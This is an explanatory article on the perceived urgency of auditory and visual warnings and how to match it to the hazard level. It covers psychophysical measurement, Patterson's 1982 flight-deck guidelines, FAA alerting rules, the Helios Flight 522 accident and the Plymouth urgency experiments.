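# Perceived urgency of warnings and how to match it to the hazard

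## What perceived urgency is and how it is measured

Perceived urgency is how strongly a warning makes a person feel that they must act soon, regardless of what the warning refers to. A fast, high-pitched, repeating sound usually feels more urgent than a slow, low one, and colour and wording have a similar effect in printed warnings. Psychologists have measured perceived urgency since the 1980s, mostly with sounds. Judy Edworthy and Elizabeth Hellier, at Plymouth in England, did much of the early work, partly because how urgent a warning feels often doesn't match the actual danger.

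Arrabito, Mondor and Kent (2001), in *Perceived Urgency of Non-Verbal Auditory Alarms in the CH146 Griffon Helicopter*, played five cockpit alarms from the Griffon, a Canadian military helicopter, over headphones to 25 Griffon pilots and 50 non-pilots. They asked listeners to rate the urgency of each sound from 0 to 100 without telling them what it stood for. Listeners rated the signal for an incoming radio call as more urgent than the alarm for a descent below a preset altitude, which tied for last with the signal for an encrypted radio message. A crew can usually answer a call late with little harm, but an unnoticed descent can end in a crash. Pilots' and non-pilots' ratings did not differ significantly.

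The pilots then ranked the same alarms by the urgency of the situations they signal. Pilots' ratings of the sound did not correlate significantly with their rankings of the situation for any of the five alarms. This is a fairly weak test because it compares pilots on a single alarm rather than comparing the alarms, so the order of the sounds is more informative.

### Hazard level and urgency mapping

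The hazard level of a warning is how serious, likely and imminent the harm it warns of is. Many papers use the term situational urgency instead. *Modeling the perceived urgency of multitone signals* (Haas and Edworthy, 1995) defines this as the urgency of the situation or condition that the signal represents. *Improving auditory warning design* (Edworthy, Loxley and Dennis, 1991), as quoted in *Recognizability and Perceived Urgency of Bicycle Bells* (Frohmann, Weger and Höldrich, 2018), defines it as the degree of urgency that an operator "has learned to associate with the warning". The two definitions give different results when the operator has learned to associate the wrong degree of urgency with a warning. In practice, researchers often have to rely only on someone's judgement of the hazard, as in the Griffon study, which took its hazard levels from the pilots.

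Urgency mapping means designing warnings so that their perceived urgency rises and falls with the hazard level. Hellier and Edworthy (1999), in *On using psychophysical techniques to achieve urgency mapping in auditory warnings*, treat this as a well-established design goal. It is harder to say how much good it does when designers achieve it.

### Loudness, detectability, annoyance and priority

Perceived urgency is easily confused with related qualities such as loudness, which is only one of its causes. In *Quantifying the Perceived Urgency of Auditory Warnings*, Hellier and Edworthy (1989) played all their test sounds at the same level, and listeners still heard large differences in urgency when the sounds were faster, longer or repeated more often.

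Detectability is how readily a person notices a warning. A Virginia Tech study, *The perceived urgency and detection time of multi-tone and frequency-modulated warning signals* (1993), tested signals against steady machinery noise, varying the sound level, the type of pulse and the silence between pulses. Raising the level made the signals feel more urgent and shortened the time people took to detect them. Shortening the silence between pulses also made them feel more urgent but did not change detection time.

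That last result has a limitation. *Evaluating Warning Sound Urgency With Reaction Times* (Suied, Susini and McAdams, 2008) discusses an experiment by Haas and Casali that varied the same three features. Each pulse lasted 350 ms and people responded after about 450 ms on average, so most of them had reacted before they could hear any rhythm. The paper's own experiment, which compared regular and irregular rhythms, gives better evidence that the two properties differ. Listeners rated the two rhythms as about equally urgent (0.49 and 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1). Yet when they were busy with another task, the regular rhythm produced 64 outlying response times and the irregular one only 37. Irregularity seems to have drawn listeners' attention back when it wandered, without making the sound seem more urgent.

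Annoyance also needs to be measured separately. *Multimodal urgency coding*, a series of experiments on in-vehicle warnings, includes separate ratings of urgency, annoyance and acceptability for signals that people hear, see or feel. The distinction matters to designers because staff may switch off a warning they hate. Hellier and Edworthy based their 1989 sounds on a method that the hearing researcher Roy Patterson had devised to avoid startling or unpleasant warnings, and the sounds still covered a wide range of urgency.

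Finally, a designer or a standard may assign a signal a formal priority. *A Handbook for Signal Design* (Ruskin, Rice and Ruskin, 2022), a draft for the US Federal Aviation Administration, sorts air traffic control signals into four priorities, from immediate danger down to equipment faults. Listeners may not be able to hear which priority a signal has been assigned. In *Anesthesia Providers’ Perspectives on the Redesigned Philips Acoustic Alarm System*, a survey at a single centre, staff had mostly struggled to tell medium-priority from high-priority alarms before the redesign. Afterwards they had more trouble telling low from medium.

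### Three parts of the hazard level

Some warning systems record a hazard's severity, its likelihood and the time left to act separately. OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010), a standard format for public emergency messages, has a field for each. In the World Meteorological Organization's guide *CAP Alert Elements*, "extreme" severity means an extraordinary threat to life or property, and a "likely" event has a probability of at least 50%. The protocol uses "urgency" only for the time left to act, which is narrower than what psychologists call situational urgency.

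Timing also distinguishes kinds of signal that everyday speech treats as the same. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2019) describes a scheme in which an alarm marks a danger that exists now, such as a stopped heart, and an alert comes before the danger, perhaps ten minutes before a patient is expected to deteriorate. Either danger may be fatal, but an alert gives staff time to think. In Ruskin and colleagues' version, "warning" covers only permanent notices of an unchanging hazard, but research on perceived urgency generally uses the word for all three kinds of signal.

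The possible harm, the time left and the likelihood of harm can call for different levels of urgency. Air traffic controllers receive a minimum safe altitude warning when an aircraft is too low or appears likely to become so. The possible harm is a crash and the time left may be very short, so both call for a signal as urgent as any in the room. But likelihood alone would call for a milder one. Ruskin and colleagues cite an estimate that 91% of these warnings in en-route airspace needed no intervention from the controller. Some of those aircraft were in no danger, and in other cases the controller may already have dealt with the problem.

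The perceived urgency of a sound varies only from less to more. To match warning sounds to hazards, designers therefore first have to rank the hazards in a single order that combines severity, likelihood and time. That ranking depends on a judgement about what matters, which listening tests cannot provide.

### Ranking, comparing and rating

The simplest way to measure perceived urgency is to ask people to rank warnings by urgency. In a paired comparison, they hear two warnings and pick the more urgent one, then do the same for every other pair. The method is dependable but slow, since seven sounds make 21 pairs.

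In 1989, Hellier and Edworthy ran four experiments, each comparing the urgency of seven bursts, which are patterns of short pulses that usually last one or two seconds. Twelve students heard the bursts three at a time and chose the most urgent, then the next most urgent. Each ranking settles three pairs, so seven trials with the right groups of three cover all 21 pairs. This shortcut keeps listeners from tiring.

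Comparisons also show whether a listener is consistent. Somebody who judges A more urgent than B, and B more urgent than C, should not then judge C more urgent than A. Hellier and Edworthy counted these contradictions and used them to calculate a coefficient, with a maximum of 1 for perfectly consistent choices. It was between 0.84 and 0.94, so the students were not guessing.

Researchers use magnitude estimation to measure how far apart warnings are in urgency, which a ranking does not show. People give numbers in proportion to how strong an impression feels, so a sound that seems twice as urgent should get twice the number. The students in 1989 had to give 100 to the most urgent sound they could imagine and 0 to the least urgent, and keep the ratios right in between. These instructions conflict slightly, because a listener who has given one sound 60 would need 120 for a sound that feels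 twice as urgent, which is above the maximum.

Other versions of magnitude estimation set no upper limit on ratings. People either choose their own numbers (a free modulus) or rate sounds relative to a reference sound that the experimenter has given a number (a fixed modulus). In *An Investigation into the Perceived Urgency of Auditory Warnings*, Hellier (1991) compared both with category estimation and cross-modality matching. In category estimation, people sort sounds into labelled classes. In cross-modality matching, they adjust something they perceive with another sense, such as the length of a line, until it feels as strong as the sound. Hellier recommended the free modulus or cross-modality matching.

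The ratings in the 1989 experiments agreed well with the rankings, with average correlations from 0.79 to 0.94. The same twelve people produced both, so the agreement shows that their judgments were reliable, but not that laboratory ratings predict what anyone would do in a cockpit.

Average ratings of any kind can hide disagreement between people. In *Relation between perceived urgency of alarm signals and psychoacoustic parameters*, 45 listeners judged sounds that varied in sharpness, which is roughly the share of high frequencies in a sound. Sharper sounds were clearly more urgent to 70% of the listeners but somewhat less urgent to the rest.

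An alarm's meaning also affects how urgent it seems, because listeners do not separate sound from meaning as cleanly as the definition of perceived urgency does. In *Perception of urgency and alarm design*, Drake, Rivenez and colleagues could explain the urgency of artificial alarms by their acoustic properties, but the explanation did not carry over to real ones. People who have worked with an alarm know what it is for, and they cannot easily set that aside when asked about the sound alone.

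### Stevens's power law

Magnitude estimates make it possible to relate the feeling to the physical signal. The usual tool is a law that the psychologist S. S. Stevens proposed in 1957:

felt strength = *k* × (physical value)^*m*

The constant *k* depends on the units, and the exponent *m* determines how fast the feeling grows as the physical value increases. Taking logarithms of both sides gives a straight line with slope *m*, so researchers find *m* by plotting the logarithm of the ratings against the logarithm of the physical value and measuring the slope.

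When *m* is exactly 1, the sensation grows in proportion to the signal. For example, a line twice as long looks twice as long. With an exponent below 1 the sensation grows more slowly than the signal, and with an exponent above 1 it grows faster. Appalachian State University's *Stevens' Power Law* lists typical values. The brightness of a patch of light in the dark has an exponent of 0.33, so doubling the light makes it look only 1.26 times as bright, and making it look twice as bright takes about eight times the light. Muscle force has an exponent of 1.7, so doubling the force makes the effort feel 3.25 times as great, and making the effort feel twice as great takes only about one and a half times the force.

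The exponent measures how strongly perceived urgency responds when a designer changes the signal. If speed has a higher exponent than length, speeding up a warning adds more urgency than lengthening it by the same proportion, without making people listen for longer. In 1989, Hellier and Edworthy found exponents below 1 for repetition, speed and length.

### Response time

Ratings record what people feel, or what they are willing to report. Response time measures behaviour, on the assumption that people should react faster to a warning that feels urgent.

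Suied and colleagues had 13 people follow a moving target on a screen with one hand and press a key with the other as soon as they heard a sound. The pulses started every 300 ms in one sound and every 100 ms in the other. The average urgency rating was 0.2 for the slower sound and 0.7 for the faster one, and response time fell from 406 to 396 ms. In a second experiment, they lowered the faster sound by 5.4 decibels so that both seemed equally loud, and response times still differed by about the same amount.

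The effect on behaviour was real but tiny compared with the effect on ratings. Other results are mixed. *The Relationship between Task Performance, Reaction Time, and Perceived Urgency* (Edworthy, Hellier and colleagues, 2000) found faster responses to highly urgent warnings than to medium or low ones. But according to Suied and colleagues' review of earlier work, *A psychophysiological evaluation of the perceived urgency of auditory warning signals* (Burt, Bartolome and colleagues, 1995) found no significant difference in response time between urgency levels.

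Part of the problem is that the task requires no decision. Participants press the same key for every sound, whereas a driver has to choose between braking and steering. Suied and colleagues expected larger differences in realistic settings, but their experiments did not test this. *Reaction Times to Auditory Warnings* points out that accuracy matters as well as speed.

### Two kinds of mismatch

A warning can feel too urgent or not urgent enough for its hazard level. Researchers expect each mismatch to cause different harm, but these expectations are hypotheses until evidence from working systems supports them.

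A warning that feels too urgent can be expected to pull people away from more important work. Suied and colleagues recount Patterson's observation that warnings in aircraft and hospitals could distract people just when their workload was highest. If several warnings sound together, the person may also deal with the wrong one first. Over time, people might learn to discount urgent sounds in general, but the support for this idea is indirect. Ruskin and colleagues describe a "cry-wolf effect", in which operators disable or downgrade a signal that they find unreliable, but that research concerns false alarms, which sound when the hazard is absent. The radio call in the Griffon was real every time, and the false-alarm research does not show whether people stop believing a truthful signal because it sounds too dramatic.

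If a warning does not feel urgent enough, people are likely to respond late or deal with less important matters first. Arrabito and colleagues suggest that coding urgency accurately may shorten the time a crew takes to address the problem. A 10 ms difference in pressing a key can explain little of that reduction. If weak warnings do delay people, the delay probably comes after the key press, when they decide what to do first.

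When the sounds in a room have no general relation to the hazards, both errors occur together. Meredith and Edworthy, in *Are there too many alarms in the intensive care unit*, name this as a possible source of confusion among hospital staff. Edworthy and colleagues ran a small laboratory test of mismatch in their second experiment. People did an addition task whenever a warning sounded, and the urgency of the warning either matched the difficulty of the sum or did not. Mismatch made performance worse, but only in some conditions.

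## Flight-deck warnings and the 1982 guidelines

By 1982 some airliners had as many as sixteen warning and alert sounds on the flight deck. Manufacturers had added them one at a time over many years, and pilots found them too numerous, too loud and confusing. Roy Patterson, of the Medical Research Council's Applied Psychology Unit in Cambridge, wrote *Guide lines for auditory warning systems on civil aircraft* (1982) for the UK's Civil Aviation Authority. It explains what was wrong with the existing sounds and how to build better ones. Hellier and Edworthy later used Patterson's method.

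### Complaints from the flight deck

Patterson cites interviews at British Airways in which pilots rated no warning too soft and often rated the most important ones too loud. A survey of 46 airlines concluded that most of the warnings were so loud that crews could not coordinate normally while the sound lasted. Measurements on a Boeing 727 supported the pilots. The strongest part of its warning horn reached 108 decibels, and some parts exceeded Patterson's recommended maximum by as much as 23 decibels. He estimated that lowering the horn by about 20 decibels, which removes 99% of its acoustic power, would not make it less effective.

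Patterson (1990), in *Auditory warning sounds in the work environment*, reports that three of the eleven warning sounds on a Boeing 747 were too soft rather than too loud, including the one for flying too fast.

Most of the warnings crews heard were either false or a routine result of what they were doing. The overspeed warning, for example, could sound whenever an aircraft went from level flight into a descent. If a crew expected a loud warning, one of them might sit with a finger over the cancel button. When a loud warning came unexpectedly, the crew had to find that button before looking for the fault. The pilot of a Jetstream, a small airliner, told a confidential reporting scheme about a stall warning at night that left the pilot "frightened numb for several seconds" and looking for a way to silence it. A busy crew may also forget about a warning after cancelling it.

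The loudness made almost every warning seem like an emergency. Where the sounds differed in urgency, the order was sometimes wrong. Patterson's examples are the passenger evacuation signal and the selective call, which tells a crew that someone is calling their aircraft by radio. Both had a lower priority than the warnings that needed immediate action, but they seemed more urgent because their pulses came faster. The evacuation signal on the 747 pulsed five times a second, while the take-off warning on another airliner, the BAC 1-11, sounded two and a half times a second. Patterson inferred the urgency from the pulse rates, so this is weaker evidence than the listeners' ratings of the Griffon's radio signal, which had the same fault.

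### How to build a warning sound

Patterson's guidelines start with loudness, which has to suit the noise on the flight deck. The masked threshold of a sound is the level at which a listener can just detect it against a given background noise. The ear works roughly like a set of filters that each pass a narrow band of frequencies, so a warning tone competes mainly with noise close to its own frequency. Each band is about 15% as wide as the frequency at its centre. On a jet's flight deck, where the noise changes smoothly with frequency, this gives a simple formula:

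masked threshold (dB) = 10 log₁₀(0.15 × *f*) + *N*

Here *f* is the frequency of the tone in hertz, and *N* is the noise level near that frequency, in decibels for each hertz of bandwidth. If *N* is 50, the threshold is about 72 dB for a 1,000 Hz tone and about 78 dB for a 4,000 Hz tone. The threshold is higher at 4,000 Hz because the band is wider there and lets in more noise.

The main components of a warning should be 15 to 25 dB above the masked threshold, which means 87 to 97 dB for the 1,000 Hz tone in this example. People can hardly miss a sound that is 15 dB above threshold, and extra loudness does not help them detect or recognise it. Patterson kept the range narrow because even its lower end is fairly loud. Two test pilots later heard a warning horn at six levels in flight, and each independently chose the one level in the recommended range. This test was very small and covered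 only loudness.

The warning itself consists of short pulses. Some existing warnings went from silence to more than 100 dB in under 10 ms, fast enough to startle people. Pilots do not need to react that quickly, and they are trained not to because instant reactions are often wrong. Patterson therefore recommended rounded pulses that take 20 to 30 ms to reach full volume and about as long to fade. Each pulse should last 100 to 150 ms in all. If the gaps between these pulses are at least 150 ms, people can usually still follow speech, because the brain fills in the parts the pulses cover.

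Five or more pulses form a burst with its own rhythm, and a silence follows each burst so that the crew can talk. The interval between pulses also affects urgency, and Patterson recommended less than 150 ms for urgent warnings and more than 300 ms for non-urgent ones. He also suggested giving urgent sounds more energy in their higher harmonics and using quick pitch sweeps only for them. He offered the spacings in his prototype only as starting values, since designers would have to test each new sound. The Plymouth researchers later measured the effect of pulse spacing in experiments.

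Rhythm also helps people tell warnings apart. Patterson describes an experiment in which people with no experience of flight-deck warnings learned ten sounds from various airliners. They learned the first four to six quickly, but needed about five minutes of training for each additional sound. They tended to confuse sounds that repeated at similar rates, even when the sounds were otherwise very different. During training, they identified the fire bell correctly 98% of the time but the take-off horn only 59% of the time, often confusing the horn with the signal for a disconnected autopilot. Pilots would presumably make fewer mistakes.

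To keep the number of sounds small, Patterson adopted three priority levels from ARINC Characteristic 726, an industry document of 1979:

- Emergencies require immediate action. Each has its own sound, followed by a brief spoken message.
- Abnormal conditions require the crew's immediate awareness. They all share one sound, and a fuller spoken message then names the problem.
- Advisories require awareness but not necessarily action. A soft sound without speech tells pilots to check their displays when they have time.

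The ARINC document recommended no more than four individual emergency sounds, but Patterson thought six would be reliable. The three levels rank hazards by how soon the crew has to notice and act. This ranking is easier to apply than one that weighs severity against likelihood, but it gives a hazard that is probably harmless the same priority as a certain one if both would need immediate action.

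### The "undercarriage unsafe" prototype

Patterson illustrated the guidelines with a prototype warning for an unsafe undercarriage. Its burst has six pulses of about 100 ms each, four at regular intervals and then two at irregular ones. The burst has four versions, but the sound within each pulse never changes and the rhythm stays recognisable, so that pilots hear all four as the same warning.

In version 1 the first four pulses are well separated and equally loud, and the burst does not sound urgent. From version 2 onwards the pulses grow louder and then softer, as if an object were rushing towards the listener and then moving away. In version 3 the gaps between the first four pulses shrink to 50 ms, so the group lasts about 550 ms and sounds moderately urgent. Version 4 has no gaps, so the group lasts only about 400 ms, and it is the most urgent version.

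The complete warning runs in cycles of about 32 seconds.

| Stage | What the crew hears | Loudness |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the first cycle | Version 3 twice, then a spoken message | Moderate |
| Rest of the first cycle | Version 1 four times | Low but clearly audible |
| Start of the next cycle, if the fault remains | Version 4 and the spoken message | Top of the recommended range |
| Rest of that cycle | Version 1 again | Low but clearly audible |

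Sound takes up less than a quarter of the first cycle, so the crew can talk without cancelling the warning. Patterson hoped this would break the habit of reaching for the cancel button. If a routine manoeuvre had set off the warning, the crew could wait for the sound to stop.

He also proposed a panel on which the crew could indicate that they had heard the warning and, to show that they had understood it, where they thought the problem was. A correct answer would keep the warning quiet for longer, and a wrong one would trigger the most urgent version at once.

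The prototype's urgency depends partly on what the crew has done so far, not only on the hazard level. Patterson lowered the urgency in the quiet part of the cycle, although the undercarriage was no safer than at the start, because the crew had very probably received the message and needed to talk. He raised it again when the fault remained, since the crew might not have dealt with it and had less time left.

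Patterson had not tested the prototype on a flight deck when he published it. By 1990 he and his colleagues had designed related warnings for helicopters, hospitals and railways, and more than 150 helicopters serving North Sea oil rigs carried some of them. In a learning experiment, helicopter pilots confused a new set of ten sounds less than people had confused airliner warnings. This is good evidence that distinctive rhythms reduce confusion, but it does not show whether changing the urgency over time helps a crew respond.

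### Urgency in the US rule on flight-crew alerts

Before Patterson wrote his guidelines, US regulations ranked only those cockpit warnings given by lights in order of urgency. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Warning, caution, and advisory lights* (14 CFR 25.1322, 1976) assigned red to hazards that might need immediate corrective action and amber to conditions that might need action later.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later extended *14 CFR 25.1322* to sounds and to signals that pilots feel, such as a vibrating control stick. Amendment 131 took effect in January 2011 and applies mainly to new designs of large aircraft. Its three categories closely resemble the priority levels in Patterson's guidelines.

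| Category | When the crew must be aware | When the crew must respond | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red |
| Caution | Immediately | Afterwards | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | Not necessarily at once | Possibly afterwards | Any except red or green |

Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, for example as a light and a sound. The crew must be able to silence a distracting alert caused by a fault in the alerting system, but not with a control that they could easily press out of habit. Patterson saw a similar risk in crews reaching for the cancel button.

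Designers must limit their use of red, amber and yellow for purposes other than alerting the crew. In *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), the notice that introduced the new rule, the FAA explained that if these colours appeared all over the flight deck, pilots might become desensitised to the urgency they should convey and take longer to respond. Weather radar and terrain displays may still use them because they show real dangers. Airbus asked for permission to use red for some failure indicators that would need an immediate response only in certain situations. The FAA refused, saying that similar alerts with two meanings can confuse a crew.

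The FAA was less strict about the difference between cautions and advisories. It had proposed banning amber and yellow for advisories but dropped the idea after Boeing and Airbus objected. They argued that usable colours were limited and that no known accident or incident had resulted from a crew confusing the two. A pilot may therefore be unable to tell from an amber light alone whether it signals a caution or an advisory.

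The FAA's rule does not specify how urgent any sound should feel. An optional FAA advisory circular, also called *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), gives more detail. It lists Patterson's guidelines among its related documents and accepts the same 20 to 30 ms for a sound to rise and fade. It recommends fewer than ten distinct tones, including one general tone for warnings and another for cautions. Spoken alerts may sound urgent but not panicked, because crews from different cultures might misinterpret a panicked voice. The circular says designers should convey each alert's urgency, but it gives no scale for measuring whether they have.

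### Helios Airways Flight 522

On 14 August 2005, a Boeing 737 of the Cypriot airline Helios Airways took off from Larnaca for Athens and Prague. During their checks, the pilots had missed that the cabin pressure switch was set to manual instead of automatic, so the cabin did not pressurise properly as the aircraft climbed. *Aircraft Accident Report Helios Airways Flight HCY522* (2006), by Greece's air accident investigation board (AAIASB), describes what followed.

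About five minutes after take-off, a horn warned that the air in the cabin was as thin as it is at 10,000 feet. The pilots should have put on their oxygen masks and stopped the climb. Instead they briefly disconnected the autopilot and then pulled back the throttles, which suggests that they took the horn for a take-off warning. According to the airline's dispatcher, the captain reported a take-off warning by radio. The aircraft kept climbing and the horn kept sounding. The captain's last radio exchange ended less than eight minutes after the horn had started, and both pilots lost consciousness from lack of oxygen. The autopilot flew the aircraft to Athens, where it circled until the fuel ran out and it crashed, killing all 121 people on board.

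The 737 used the same intermittent horn for low cabin pressure and for incorrect take-off settings, such as wrongly positioned flaps. The take-off warning was supposed to sound only on the ground. According to Europe's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2009), the crew mistook the horn for a false take-off warning. The pilots therefore probably thought the warning system was faulty, when they had only minutes to act.

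There is strong evidence that the crew confused the two meanings. Their actions and the captain's reported message both fit a take-off warning. The AAIASB also notes that pilots regularly hear the horn when testing it before take-off, but may never hear it for low cabin pressure on an ordinary flight. Other crews had made the same mistake. In 2004 a NASA safety bulletin quoted a pilot who thought that if the first officer had not remembered the horn's other meaning, the crew might have kept looking for the wrong fault until they passed out. Irish investigators had already recommended adding a warning light, but Boeing replied in 2003 that it had no plans to offer one.

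The confusion was avoidable. Between 1998 and 2004 the cabin altitude horn sounded in 74 recorded pressurisation incidents on 737s, and Boeing's figures suggest that crews were responding faster by the end of that period. On a 737 flight near Edinburgh in May 2025, which the UK's AAIB investigated, the crew heard the cabin altitude warning, put on their masks and made an emergency descent.

Better urgency mapping would probably not have prevented the confusion on Flight 522. Incorrect take-off settings require a pilot to abandon the take-off immediately, and low cabin pressure requires the crew to put on masks immediately. Both would count as warnings under the 2011 rule, so both should sound very urgent. The pilots needed to know which condition they faced. A different rhythm, a labelled light or a spoken message could have identified it. The FAA's 2010 circular recommends a second cue,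 such as a light, for any sound with more than one meaning.

The accident's implications for urgency itself are less certain. The AAIASB argues that a sudden loud alarm causes stress, and that people under stress fall back on the reaction they know best. The pilots reacted quickly but wrongly, disconnecting the autopilot eight seconds after the horn started. The board also concluded that the continuing noise kept them from concentrating on the problem. They could have silenced the horn with a button beside the cabin altitude gauge, but to look there they would first have had to realise that the problem was cabin pressure.

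This supports Patterson's objection to loud, continuous warnings, but the horn was only one of several difficulties. Lack of oxygen affected the pilots' thinking at some point during the climb, a warning about equipment cooling drew their attention, and the captain and the ground engineer had trouble understanding each other. The accident cannot show how much the noise added to these problems, or whether a less urgent sound would have given the crew a better chance.

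## The Plymouth experiments on sound and urgency

Patterson advised designers to shorten the gaps between pulses in urgent warnings, but he had not measured how much urgency a given change would add. Judy Edworthy, Elizabeth Hellier and their colleagues at Plymouth began to measure this in the late 1980s. They first tested many properties of a sound to see which ones affected its perceived urgency, and in which direction, and reported part of this work to Britain's Ministry of Defence in 1989. They then used Stevens's power law to estimate how strongly some of the most important properties affected urgency.

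### Which properties make a sound urgent

Edworthy, Loxley and Dennis published the main results of the first stage in 1991, in *Improving auditory warning design*. One series of experiments varied the pitch and harmonics of single pulses and the way their loudness rose and faded. Another varied the speed, rhythm, pitch range and melody of whole bursts. All these properties had clear and consistent effects on perceived urgency.

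In an ordinary musical note, the components above the fundamental frequency lie at whole multiples of it, so a 300 Hz note also contains 600 Hz, 900 Hz and so on. Moving these components to other frequencies makes the sound harsher or more like a bell. Inharmonicity is how far the components depart from whole multiples.

*Quantifying the Perceived Urgency of Missile Warning System Audio Warning* (Tran, 2016) lists the direction of most of the effects. The melody entry in the table below comes from Drake and colleagues, who built their own alarms using the Plymouth rules.

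| Property | More urgent | Less urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental frequency | High | Low |
| Harmonics | Irregular | Regular |
| Rise and fade of each pulse | Quick | Slow |
| Gaps between pulses | Short | Long |
| Number of pulses | Many | Few |
| Rhythm | Regular | Syncopated |
| Melody | Wide range, random changes | Narrow range, falling pitch |

Rhythm had a slight effect. The quick pulses in Drake and colleagues' alarms took 20 ms to reach full volume, and the slow ones took 130 or 180 ms. A 20 ms rise is within Patterson's limits, so a quick rise need not startle anyone.

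In the last experiment of the 1991 paper, the Plymouth group used these findings to design 13 warnings and predict their order of urgency. The order listeners gave correlated highly with the predicted one. This result is more useful to a designer than the separate results, because a real warning combines pitch, speed and rhythm.

Drake and colleagues also built 13 alarms this way, and the correlation between predicted and judged urgency was 0.94. They then checked whether people were judging the sound itself. One group of listeners, told nothing about urgency, judged only how different the alarms were from each other. A second group judged urgency as well. The researchers used multidimensional scaling to turn each group's judgements into a map on which similar alarms lie close together. The main axes of the two maps were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.95. Pitch range, pulse shape,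 harmonic regularity and speed together explained 95% of the variation along that axis.

This was an easy test, though, because most of the properties changed together. The alarm at the urgent end had pulses every 150 ms, an average pitch of 600 Hz and random harmonics. The one at the other end had pulses every 550 ms, an average pitch of 290 Hz, regular harmonics and a slow rise. The result therefore does not show whether people would find a fast, low-pitched alarm more urgent than a slow, high-pitched one. To predict that, a designer needs to know how strong each effect is.

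### The equations of 1989

Hellier and Edworthy had already begun to estimate this in their 1989 experiments. Their twelve listeners were psychology undergraduates aged 18 to 27, ten of them women, who came for two half-hour sessions two weeks apart. Every burst used the same basic pulse, which lasted 200 ms and had 15 regular harmonics. The bursts varied as follows:

- For repetition, a pair of pulses, the first at 300 Hz and the second at 200 Hz, occurred between one and six times.
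- For speed, the gap between pulses shrank from 950 to 9 ms while the burst stayed about the same length.
- For length, the burst grew from 2 to 12 pulses, all at 300 Hz, and so from 0.4 to about 2.5 seconds.
- The fourth experiment combined repetition and speed in bursts of about equal length.

Listeners ranked the bursts almost exactly as Hellier and Edworthy had predicted. They were most consistent in the fourth experiment, which also showed that a designer can produce large differences in urgency without making a warning any longer. Hellier and Edworthy left that experiment out of the power-law analysis because two properties changed at once. The other three gave these equations, in which urgency is on the students' scale from 0 to 100:

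urgency = 22.13 × (number of repetitions)^0.69

urgency = 18.32 × (2,500 ÷ time between pulse starts in ms)^0.61

urgency = 1.65 × (length in ms)^0.49

The bracketed expression in the second equation is the number of pulses that would fit into 2.5 seconds, the longest burst the experimenters allowed.

To double the urgency, a designer has to multiply the physical value by 2^(1/*m*), where *m* is the exponent. That means 2.7 times as many repetitions, 3.1 times the speed or 4.1 times the length. A half-second burst would have to last about two seconds to feel twice as urgent. In the slowest burst of the speed experiment, pulses started every 1,150 ms, and they would have to start about every 370 ms to double its urgency.

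The equations only work within the range that the students heard. When pulses start every 437 ms, the second equation gives an urgency of about 53. Doubling that would take it above 100, the rating for the most urgent sound imaginable. It would also mean starting a pulse every 140 ms, so the pulses would overlap, since each lasts 200 ms.

Within that range, straight lines on logarithmic axes explained at least 99% of the variance in each experiment. However, each line was fitted to only seven points, and each point was an average over twelve people, which hides any disagreement between them. The bursts within an experiment also differed in only one obvious way, such as speed, so the students could easily guess what the experimenter was interested in, and this may have made their answers more orderly.

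Hellier and Edworthy concluded that repetition and speed affect urgency more strongly than length does. The evidence that repetition matters more than length is weaker than the exponents suggest, because the two experiments used nearly identical sounds. Both used bursts of 2, 4, 6, 7, 8, 10 and 12 pulses with gaps of 5 ms, but in the repetition experiment every second pulse dropped to 200 Hz. According to the equations, the longest burst had an urgency of about 76 in both experiments, while the shortest had 22 with the drop in pitch and 31 without it. The exponent for repetition therefore seems to be higher mainly because a single pair of pulses sounded less urgent with the drop in pitch. Hellier and Edworthy themselves pointed out that nobody can separate repetition from length while speed stays constant.

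### Later exponents and equal steps of urgency

In 1993 Hellier, Edworthy and Dennis applied the power law to speed, fundamental frequency, repetition and inharmonicity in a second paper with the main title *Improving auditory warning design*. All four had increased perceived urgency in Hellier's 1991 thesis, and speed conveyed it most efficiently. Russo and Jones (2007), in *Urgency is a non-monotonic function of pulse rate*, quote exponents of 1.35 for speed and 0.37 for pitch from Hellier and Edworthy's 1999 account of this research.

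With these exponents, making a warning feel twice as urgent takes either 1.7 times the speed or 6.5 times the fundamental frequency. A fundamental frequency of 200 Hz would have to rise to 1,300 Hz, which is more than two and a half octaves.

The exponent for speed, 1.35, is more than twice the 0.61 of 1989, most likely because the 1989 rating scale stopped at 100. The fastest burst in 1989 was about 5.5 times as fast as the slowest. With an exponent of 1.35, it should have felt ten times as urgent, so a student who rated the slowest burst 29, the value from the equation, would have needed to rate the fastest 290. Hellier's thesis, which scaled the same four properties as the 1993 paper, recommended methods that set no upper limit.

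Russo and Jones's own experiment supports this explanation. They let 30 listeners choose their own numbers for bursts of noise that repeated at different rates. Between about 3 and 18 bursts a second, the exponent was 1.10, much closer to the later Plymouth figure than to the earlier one, although the sounds and the laboratory were different.

Comparisons of exponents also depend on how speed is defined. In the 1989 study, the gap between pulses shrank by a factor of more than 100, but the time from the start of one pulse to the start of the next shrank by a factor of only 5.5, because each pulse lasted 200 ms. If Hellier and Edworthy had used the gap as their measure, the same ratings would have given an exponent of roughly 0.2.

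Once designers have an exponent for each property, they can work out which changes should add equal urgency. To make a warning feel 50% more urgent at each step, a designer multiplies its speed by 1.5^(1/1.35), which is 1.35, or its pitch by 1.5^(1/0.37), which is about 3. The table shows a made-up warning that starts with a pulse every 400 ms at 150 Hz.

| Step | Urgency compared with the start | If only speed changes: time between pulse starts | If only pitch changes: fundamental frequency |
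|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 400 ms | 150 Hz |
| One | 1.5 | 296 ms | 450 Hz |
| Two | 2.25 | 219 ms | 1,340 Hz |
| Three | 3.4 | 162 ms | 4,020 Hz |

Three steps of speed are practical, but three steps of pitch range from a low hum to a whistle, and few designers would want both sounds in one set of warnings.

Hellier, Edworthy and Dennis calculated equal steps for three of their four properties, combined them in a new set of sounds and predicted the order of urgency. The prediction correlated highly with listeners' judgements. But the steps were not fully interchangeable, since some properties still contributed more to urgency than others. One explanation they offered is that a step takes up more of the usable range for some properties than for others. In the table, one step of pitch covers far more of its usable range than one step of speed does, and listeners may respond to the share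 of the range covered as well as to the step itself.

The method also applies to warnings other than tones. In *Using Psychophysics to Design Speech Warnings*, Hellier, Weedon and colleagues applied it to the speed of spoken words, and *Multimodal urgency coding* extends it to lights and vibrations.

### Why speed and pitch sound urgent

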